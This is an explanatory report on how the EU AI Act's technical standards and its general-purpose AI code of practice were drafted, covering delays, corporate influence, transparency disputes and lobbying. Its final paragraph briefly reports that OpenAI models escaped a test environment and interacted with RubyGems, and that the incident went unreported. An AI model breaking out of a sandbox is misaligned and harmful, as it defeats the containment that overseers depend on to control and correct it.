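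The secretariat blamed technical complexity, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated arguments about working methods, participation rules and governance. The workload was so heavy that the committee issued a paper on managing stress in March 2025.

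The Commission contributed as well. It asked for standards before the law was final, so the drafters spent their first year writing standards for a law that could still change. Its full review of the drafts came only two months before the original deadline, leaving little time to fix the problems it found.

Some of the delay probably comes from the gaps in research that Reuel and colleagues found. The Commission asked the committee for standards that reflect the state of the art, which it defined as accepted good practice and not experimental research. Where no accepted practice exists, the committee has to create one by agreement, which is slow. But research gaps can't explain all of the delay. Quality management depends less on unsolved research than almost anything else on the list, and its standard still arrived 15 months after the original deadline. The politics of reaching agreement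 seems the likelier cause in that case.

If so, part of the delay came from letting more people in. More participants bring more knowledge but also more objections, and consensus takes longer when many of them are still learning the procedure. A small committee of experienced industry engineers might well have finished sooner, but others might not have accepted its work.

### Six drafts for a small group

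In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing those drafts would receive them "for information and final comments". If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a second vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the standard's next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

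Smith wrote of a tension between meeting the deadline and producing standards that were technically sound and had broad support. The more specific objection is that comments may come too late to change the text. An expert who used to argue over a clause in a working group now sees it when it is nearly finished. A consumer group that spots a serious flaw during the enquiry may see the flawed text gain legal force while its comment waits for a revision. National bodies could still vote a draft down, as they did with quality management, but rejecting a whole standard to fix one clause is out of proportion, and few would want to be blamed for more delay.

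CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defended the plan. The organisations said they had consulted the officially recognised groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

The shortcut made no difference to EN 18286, which failed its enquiry and so went to a second vote. But the shortcut may outlast the emergency. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* announces that European standards in general will by default be published directly after a positive enquiry, with a second vote only if the committee has made technical changes since the enquiry. The reforms start in the last quarter of 2026. In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standardisation. EUbusiness'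 *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists a faster process and more representation of smaller companies among the proposal's aims.

### Moving the deadline

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but by autumn 2025 it was clear that most of the standards would not exist by then. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The package would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported.

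The law that followed in 2026 delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. It did not change the substance of those duties. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is August 2028.

Missing standards were a real reason for the delay, even though companies are not legally required to use harmonised standards. They could have shown compliance with the Act in another way, but at greater cost and with less certainty that an authority would agree. A large company with a legal department could probably have managed this, but the added cost and uncertainty might have been a serious problem for a small firm with one product.

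The Commission also had a broader motive. It presented the package as a way to cut administrative burdens and give businesses more time for innovation, so it might have wanted a postponement even if the standards had been ready. The choice of which duties to postpone mildly supports the official explanation. The duties that depended on JTC 21 were postponed, while the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026. But the high-risk duties are also the more burdensome ones, so a Commission trying only to cut burdens would have chosen much the same duties to postpone. The late standards probably made it easy for the Commission to defend a postponement that it also wanted for the sake of business.

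Tying the law's start to the standards, as the Commission first proposed, would also have created an incentive to delay the standards, at least until some final cut-off. Companies sit on the committee that writes them, and some of those companies would presumably prefer the duties to come later. Neither Smith nor the secretariat accuses anyone of stalling. Fixed dates remove most of this incentive, though one postponement may encourage hopes of another.

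### The position in December 2026

EN 18286 appears to be the only standard requested by the Commission that CEN and CENELEC have published, and the only one that the Commission has cited. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but these include technical reports and standards that the Commission did not request, such as one on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

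Some of the other standards are well advanced. Finland's enquiry on the risk-management draft ran from May to July 2026, and Germany's ran from September to November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh's *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. A CEN-CENELEC newsletter headline in late October used the phrase "final stretch".

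| Subject | Standard | Last reported stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began in May 2026 | iTeh |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 | ETUC |
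| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | About to go to the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 | ETUC |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In drafting, February 2026 | ETUC |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In drafting, February 2026 | ETUC |

The Commission cited the quality-management standard almost nine months after the standard's enquiry ended. If the risk-management standard takes as long from the end of the German enquiry, the Commission will cite it in August 2027, four months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Citation could come sooner if the draft passes its enquiry, but would come later if the Commission finds the draft inadequate. The risk-management draft will be harder to assess than the quality-management one because the Commission will have to decide whether a standard that sets no acceptable risk levels satisfies Article 9.

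### If the standards fail

The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if, among other reasons, the standards are late, do not match its request or neglect fundamental rights. A system that meets these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. An explanatory passage of the Act (unofficial copy, Springlex 2024) adds that when a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take this into account before turning to common specifications. The secretariat listed complexity first among the causes of delay.

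The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

The fallback requires knowledge that the Commission lacks, which was the reason for delegating the work. A dozen officials could find faults in other people's drafts, but writing a usable specification for robustness or data quality from scratch is a much bigger job. The standards organisations know this, so the threat to take the work back puts little pressure on them. The Commission might not be free to start from the existing drafts, because experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC. It could more easily write specifications for quality management or logging, where the task is mostly to turn legal duties into procedures,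 than for accuracy, where it would have to choose metrics and defend them.

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, about six weeks after the planned publication date of the cybersecurity standard. Unless the remaining drafts move much faster than the first one did, the Commission will have to extend the request, as it did in 2025, or write something itself.

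## European AI standards: who takes part and who can see the work

Some of the experts who write these standards work for companies that will have to follow them. Their number is hard to establish because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Two attempts to count them, made within a few months of each other, seem to give opposite answers.

### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, an investigation from early 2025, identified 143 people as members of JTC 21. The campaign group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. Corporations were represented by 54 of the 143 people and consultancies by 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from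 civil society.

The committee has its own figures, from a questionnaire that its task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to ETUC, which leads the group, the questions covered members' countries, gender, the interests they represent, experience with standards and available time. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

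A LinkedIn search finds people who advertise their membership. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have much more reason to do that than civil servants, so the search probably exaggerates the share of consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume such a bias, but it acknowledged that it could not confirm everyone's membership and that its list was incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200.

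The questionnaire went to the right people, but those who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer it. The Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate and no breakdown by group. The full results are on an online platform that requires a login.

The two counts could describe much the same committee and differ mainly in how they classify consultants. In the LinkedIn sample, 65 of the 143 people (45%) came from neither corporations nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves "independent", the non-business share would have passed one half, and if all of them had, it would have reached 62%. Self-employed consultants might well describe themselves that way on a form, whoever pays their fees. A difference in classification seems more likely than a large change in membership over a few months, although new experts were joining at the time. The Commission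 had acknowledged in January 2025 that industry was still in the majority.

### How companies gain influence

Each national standards body that votes on drafts settles its position in a domestic "mirror committee". A company that pays the membership fees can join the national body of every EU country where it has a branch, and can then ask to join each delegation. A small firm with one office in Germany can join only the German body.

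Few of these bodies publish lists of their members, but business dominates the lists that Corporate Europe Observatory found. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French committee, and civil society holds 4%. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation after Brexit, two of the 89 members come from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members are from industry, and branches of the electronics company Philips outnumber civil society organisations. A consumer group can therefore argue well in a European working group and still have almost no allies when countries decide how to vote.

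Working groups decide by consensus, so a point carries more weight when several people make it. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to voice very similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Shared employers are hard to spot because participants hear only a speaker's name and country. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts defend comments that came from colleagues at the same company in another country.

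Consultants make it even harder to tell who is taking part, since they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Some sources said that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in the national bodies of countries where they have no office. The consultancy Ernst & Young, which had previously assessed draft standards for the Commission, has several people in JTC 21. The Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

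These accounts come from a small number of interviewees, several of them anonymous, and the group that interviewed them campaigns against corporate lobbying. The accounts are decent evidence that companies coordinate their delegates, but they can't show how often this happens or how many clauses it has changed.

Fewer people write standards than belong to the committees. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the discussion. The closer the finished standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

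This is also one of the best ways for practical knowledge to reach the committee. A policy that a company has used on real products contains lessons that an outsider would struggle to work out. But it also contains the company's choices about cost and acceptable risk, and only someone who knows what else the company could have done can tell the lessons from the choices. A campaigner who first sees the text as a complete draft has to find those choices before arguing about them.

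Companies also take on organisational work. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted a plenary meeting at the company's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, so a Microsoft employee can't simply vote for what Microsoft wants, but they can still decide how hard to press a point and when to ask an awkward question.

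### Where the companies lost

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission later judged unsuitable, suggests that these advantages have limits. According to one participant, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the item. But the experts agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required.

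The companies lost the argument, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large technology companies wanted such delays because they prefer to settle standards at the global level. The article offers no document or admission to support this suspicion.

Global standards committees are harder for civil society to join than European ones. Groups that the EU funds to take part in European standardisation have no automatic right to attend the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and Dornier said that attending both the European and global committees would require double the resources. Corporate experts are often active in both. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones, so many disputes may have been settled before the European drafting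 began.

The international definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against their own opportunities and profits. An expert who sat on both the international committee and its European counterpart, JTC 21, said nobody had challenged the definition at the global level until JTC 21 considered it as part of a legal framework. In this case, the European committee noticed a value judgement in the definition that a more uniform group had not challenged.

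### What participation costs

Experts usually cover their own travel and hotel bills. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents, and then sat opposite people with twenty years' experience who knew the rules by heart. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that attending meetings and collecting her members' comments was a full-time job. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources, even when non-profits mobilise everything they can.

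The Commission's June 2025 evaluation of the standards system lists similar obstacles: the length of the process, the cost of taking part, how standards bodies govern themselves, and a lack of awareness and skills. ETUC reports that the French standards body is using EU money to prepare training for current and prospective members. Training should help newcomers who do not know the procedure, but not organisations that cannot spare anyone to attend.

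BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) says the standardisation system is ill-equipped to deal with AI's risks to consumers, and distinguishes between being present and having an impact. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the Commission could write common specifications to cover safety and rights concerns that the standards miss, and that a new benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Civil society would then not have to win every argument inside the committee, though companies would presumably lobby the new institute too.

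### The case for industry, and the counterweights

The Commission defends the companies' role by saying that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. Its officials told JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 that the committee's delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, so removing industry experts would presumably have made the delays worse. In a written response quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission added that civil society clearly has more experts in AI standards work than in standards work for other safety laws.

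This defence is convincing for a robustness test but weaker for a value question, such as how much bias a hiring system is allowed to have. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they also observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence of compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as how flammable a toy is.

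EU law guarantees four kinds of interest a place in European standardisation: small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The EU pays one organisation for each. These are average annual grants for work on standards of every kind, as the European Commission reported them to the Ombudsman:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
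| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

EU funding for these organisations totals about €4.2 million a year, and an unknown share of it goes to AI. The Commission's evaluation found that this funding mostly offsets their costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says it is often insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant may cover everything an organisation does and still leave it with one person where a company has four.

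Whoever leads a working group decides when it has reached consensus, so the leadership posts matter. SBS holds the most important one because its group drafts the standards on risk and quality management. SBS represents small businesses, which would probably resist a standard that only a company with a large legal department could follow. That is a useful check on the biggest companies. But small businesses also want low compliance costs, as large companies do, so a job applicant whom software wrongly rejects can't rely on them. ETUC's interests are closer to that applicant's, but the task group it leads reports on participation and proposes ways to widen it, and does not draft the technical standards.

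Other civil society organisations also take part, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. According to ETUC, about 200 people registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, and representatives of the non-profit SaferAI attended as members of their national delegations. Joining a national delegation could give a group more influence than taking part as a partner organisation, because national delegations have votes.

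Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving protection for fundamental rights. Outsiders can do little to check this claim, or the claim that companies are weakening that protection, because they can't trace a clause to whoever proposed it.

### Two judgments and a dispute over minutes

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the information is in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory leaves out these exceptions and quotes the rule as a flat ban. Participants seem to read the code broadly too, as one from a non-profit believed that the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

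In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials called transparency a key principle of the standards organisations. They also said data protection and copyright prevented them from sharing the minutes widely with the public.

The campaigners' legal case rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private organisations write them. It also required the Commission to monitor standards work. Two non-profits that want the law to be free to read, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for four harmonised standards. *When the technical meets the political*, from johansen.se, recounts that the Commission refused and that the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in July 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of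 Justice overturned that decision, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because people should have free access to the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants to extend this reasoning to how the standards are drafted. It argues that if the standards are law and affect fundamental rights, the public should know who wrote them and who those people work for. It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, to make consultants name their clients, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

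The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes and agendas because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. But the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, points out that the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process.

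The Commission's reading is legally coherent, but it gives the public a right to read a standard only after the important choices have been made. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, since anyone can comment on a draft through a national body, but the draft doesn't show which options the committee rejected. The commercial argument is plausible for drafts, since giving them away might reduce CEN and CENELEC's sales, but people don't buy a standard to see a list of its authors' employers. Data protection is a better objection to publishing that list, though experts could consent to publication when they join.

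The Commission also said it could not release affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. At least five AI Office officials can log in to the committee's folders there, but they can't look up a commenter's employer.

This weakens supervision by the Commission as well as by the public. In economic models of biased advice, a regulator can learn from interested parties because it knows roughly how each one is biased. An official who hears the same point from five experts in five countries should give it much less weight if they all work for one company. Officials who attend meetings probably recognise the regular participants, but a consultant may be the only person in the room who knows who the client is.

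The campaigners proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI providers and the knowledge they bring. That is a sound objection to banning conflicts but not to requiring their disclosure, since CEN and CENELEC could admit a company's engineer and publish the company's name. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

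### The Ombudsman's decision

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened the inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also wrote that the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce, or how, seemed hard to reconcile with the case law. The Commission answered that the quotation was incomplete, and accepted its duties under that case law.

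Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. Standards also undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so.

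The Ombudsman's finding on review carries some weight because earlier assurances had come mostly from the Commission itself. The Ombudsman had asked to inspect the results of the Commission's interim reviews, and the Commission supplied extensive documents. But an ombudsman's office examines whether an institution acted properly and is not equipped to judge whether a robustness test works. The committee could also still be unbalanced even if the Commission did its job.

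The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run CEN and CENELEC, but it has some leverage over them. It helps to fund both organisations and writes the standardisation requests, which already oblige them to report on how they have included small firms and civil society. In a future request, the Commission could ask for the number of experts by type of employer, with consultants counted separately. That would settle most of the argument over the two counts without naming anyone.

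The law may also change. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. It would also cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A shorter process could help organisations that can't afford to attend meetings for six years, unless the time is saved by shortening comment periods.

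## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

When the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, the makers of those models had no harmonised standards to follow, and JTC 21's record suggests they would have waited years for them. The Act provided for a code of practice as a faster stopgap, detailing how these companies can meet their duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, and about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. The experts finished ten weeks after the legal deadline.

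### What a signature is worth

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, although some open-source models are exempt from the transparency chapter. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models that pose systemic risk. These providers have to write a framework for managing risk, test the model at set points in its development, compare the results with thresholds they fixed in advance, and send the AI Office a report around the time of release. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, write that the drafters expected this chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers, whereas the Act's computing threshold already covered about 33 models. They call this a discrepancy, but one company can have several models, so the two figures may be compatible.

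Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that they do, which takes more work and may attract more scrutiny. Commentators disagree about what signatories get in return. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, they gain a presumption of compliance. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), writes that this presumption depends on the Commission formally approving the code through an implementing act, a measure that applies a law without adding to it. Such an act would also give the code general validity across the EU.

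On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that found the code adequate, but it did not formally approve the code. A member of the European Parliament was still asking it to do so that autumn. Without formal approval, the code is mainly a guide for companies to how the Commission, as enforcer, is likely to interpret the law, and it doesn't prevent the Commission from changing that interpretation.

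### Four versions in ten months

The AI Office called for participants in July 2024 and opened the process online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. The participants included model providers, firms that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. They divided into four working groups on transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risk, technical ways of reducing it, and governance inside companies.

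Each group had about 300 members, according to MediaLaws. At the online meetings, members could answer polls, type questions into a form or ask to speak, but the organisers preselected ten speakers per meeting. Members could also comment in writing, but only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which began on 23 October 2024 and had reached their fourth round by late March.

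| Version | Published | Written comments from participants |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 submissions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Open until 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Open until 30 March 2025 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No further round |

The figure of 354 comes from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The Commission's announcement of the next version, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), credits feedback for the draft's improvements but gives no count.

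The chairs had five weeks to turn the first draft into the second, and the comment period took up part of that. Even with the full five weeks, they would have had to read about ten of the 354 submissions a day, while also meeting the working groups, the providers, national officials and a working group of the European Parliament. They may well have read everything, but they can hardly have discussed much of it with the people who sent it. Participants were rushed too. The second comment period ran over Christmas, and the third lasted 19 days. According to MediaLaws, this pace favoured large organisations and penalised anyone who couldn't give the code a full working day.

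The third draft attracted so much criticism that drafting paused. The Commission had said in March that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on others' models. MediaLaws reports that civil society never got any, but that there were consultations with providers during the pause, before the final text appeared.

### How the duty to use outside evaluators shrank

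The second draft already included model evaluations among its safety measures, and one of the later disputes was over who should carry them out. Commitment II.11 of the third draft, as Ebers describes it on Verfassungsblog, required providers to obtain an external assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before putting a model on the market. The final code requires external evaluation only "under specific circumstances", in Soder and Prović's summary. The duty therefore seems to have narrowed between March and July 2025, though it is hard to tell by how much from these two descriptions. Ebers was arguing that the draft went too far and had reason to describe the duty at its broadest.

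Several people had wanted a change like this. Ebers argued in April that the Act requires adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but not testing by outsiders. Industry associations said the code as a whole went beyond the law, and large US companies pressed for a weaker text. But Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that a group of members of the European Parliament objected to the result, alleging that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency measures and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. One of the group, Brando Benifei, who had helped to negotiate the Act, said providers had "obtained important concessions".

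The timing is consistent with lobbying, but also with the chairs having decided that Ebers was right about the law or that there were too few competent evaluators. The Commission's announcements don't help distinguish between these explanations, because in them the Commission attributes changes to feedback in general and never to a particular commenter.

Earlier drafts also contained provisions on whistleblowers, but the final text only refers to the existing EU directive. The second draft included sample performance indicators, which would have let the AI Office measure whether a commitment was working, but the final code has none. A worry about exceeding the law could explain why the outside evaluators and perhaps the whistleblower provisions were dropped. It can't explain why the indicators were dropped, because Article 56 of the Act says that codes should include them "as appropriate".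 The Commission accepted their absence because implementation was at an early stage and companies' capacities varied. That may be true, since nobody has much experience of measuring this kind of thing, but a company that didn't want to be measured would have made the same argument.

So companies probably influenced the code, but how much is unknown. They did not get everything they wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, thought the final provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs were worse than before, and Benifei said he and his colleagues had secured important protections for copyright and fundamental rights.

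The AI Office has since read the law more broadly than Ebers did. Ebers relied on Article 55(1)(a), which deals with model evaluation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes outside evaluators as a key element of assessing systemic risk and cites Article 55(1)(b), the general duty to assess and reduce such risks.

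### Who saw the final text

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), published ten days before the code, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director, and Oueslati worked on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. The parliamentarians' letter supports the accusation about access, stating that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament on significant changes. Both accounts come from people who wanted a stricter code, and the letter presents the providers' access to the draft only as something reported.

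There is a reasonable case for giving companies special access. The Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Providers also know things the chairs needed to know, such as how long an evaluation takes and what it tends to miss. Minutes of the provider workshops were meant to go to all participants, who could then dispute what the companies had said.

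This is a good defence of the workshops, where information passed from the companies to the drafters. It doesn't justify showing the closing text only to companies, which tells them what the regulator intends and lets them object with nobody there to answer. In Krishna and Morgan's model of expert advice, full disclosure depends on opposing experts being able to rebut each other. Civil society had a limited chance to rebut the companies until the end of March, and apparently none afterwards.

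Companies also had leverage because signing was voluntary. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, some people in the EU had come to judge the code by how many big technology companies signed it, so a company could ask for changes and hint that it might not sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, five months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission could have adopted the code, even a more rigorous one, without any signatures, and that it would have become the official yardstick anyway. That may be right in law, but if most developers had rejected the code, the AI Office would have had to assess a different method of compliance for each of them, with few staff.

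Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group also prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission hired to help with the drafting process had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The consultancies did not write the code, but if they sorted or summarised the comments, they could have affected which points the chairs noticed.

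### Experts and the limits of the law

Ebers objects to the process on more basic grounds than lobbying. A regulation governs how European standards are made, but the code had only Article 56, which lets the AI Office invite participants and says almost nothing about procedure. A few appointed academics, many of them without legal training or experience of standards, then drafted duties that could in effect become part of EU law. Besides outside evaluation, the third draft added other duties, including one requiring developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether copyrighted material had been collected by a crawler that obeyed robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated visitors to a website may copy. Ebers objected to such duties whether or not they were sensible, because Parliament and the member states had negotiated a compromise that didn't contain them.

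The Verfassungsblog article partly overstates the case in saying that Parliament had no input and member states no oversight. The chairs presented their work to national experts on 27 November 2024, to the member states' AI Board on 10 December and to a parliamentary working group on 11 December. These presentations did not amount to oversight, however, and the later letter from members of Parliament suggests that they didn't feel consulted.

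Part of Ebers's argument no longer applies. He warned the Commission against approving the third draft through an implementing act, which may not add to the law. The duty he used as his first example is narrower in the final text, and the Commission's August opinion was not an implementing act. This is a better objection than the usual one, that a voluntary code can't impose duties on anyone. Ebers anticipated the usual objection and answered that the code would shape how the Commission enforces the Act whether or not a company signs.

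The procedural half of the objection has held up better. Article 56 sets no rules on who may see a draft or when, which also made the complaint about exclusive access possible. Ebers wanted a narrower code and Nemitz and Oueslati wanted a stronger one, but a short set of binding procedural rules would have addressed much of both complaints.

### The burden on companies

Trade bodies said the final code was too demanding. CCIA called it overly prescriptive and said signatories would carry a heavier burden than other companies. In early July 2025 the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act and its code. Kent Walker of Google warned that the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

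Their best argument was that companies had too little time. The code came out 23 days before the rules applied, and the Commission had still not published its guidance on which companies the rules covered. No large organisation can reorganise its risk management in three weeks. But the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026, so companies in effect had a year. Mätzler, who represents providers, describes the office's approach during that year as very cooperative.

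CCIA and the Commission disagree about how much work the code creates for signatories, whom the Commission promised a "reduced administrative burden". Most of the leading developers signed, which suggests that they expected signing to be less burdensome than proving compliance some other way, though the burden could still be heavy. Nemitz and Oueslati add that companies often call a rule unworkable and then comply with it. Google once said that it couldn't handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", and it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

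### A process for other governments to copy

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is much more favourable, describing the process as transparent, inclusive and a playbook for governments that want to make decisions about AI democratically. Soder and Prović see the process as a possible alternative to standards bodies, whose participation fees can keep small organisations out. In the code's process, independent experts weigh the arguments of a broad group, and no company can gain votes by joining several national committees. They also warn that participation could become just for show.

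Chatham House acknowledges the complaints and asks the AI Office to work with the chairs on a public report about the problems they met, including how to keep an open consultation from becoming overcrowded, which meetings to close, and how to handle lobbying by some of the world's most powerful companies. A government would need those answers before copying the process. The six months from September to March, when drafts were published and minutes shared, are probably worth copying, but the four months after that were much less transparent.

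### Who signed, and what changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Google committed to signing despite Walker's warning. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of advanced AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

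It is hard to tell what the signatories have done differently since signing the code. The safety frameworks it requires resemble policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had, though the code is more specific, for example about setting risk thresholds in advance. Companies send reports on individual models to the AI Office, and they hand over much of the technical documentation only if an authority asks for it and states its legal grounds. Outsiders therefore see little of what the code produces, whether or not it is working.

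Many developers have published thin summaries of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, although the Act, not the code, requires them. In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the incident report that the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI had also promised to report incidents when it signed the code. One missing report is weak evidence about the whole code, but it concerns the kind of fact that the regulator can't easily get from anyone else.

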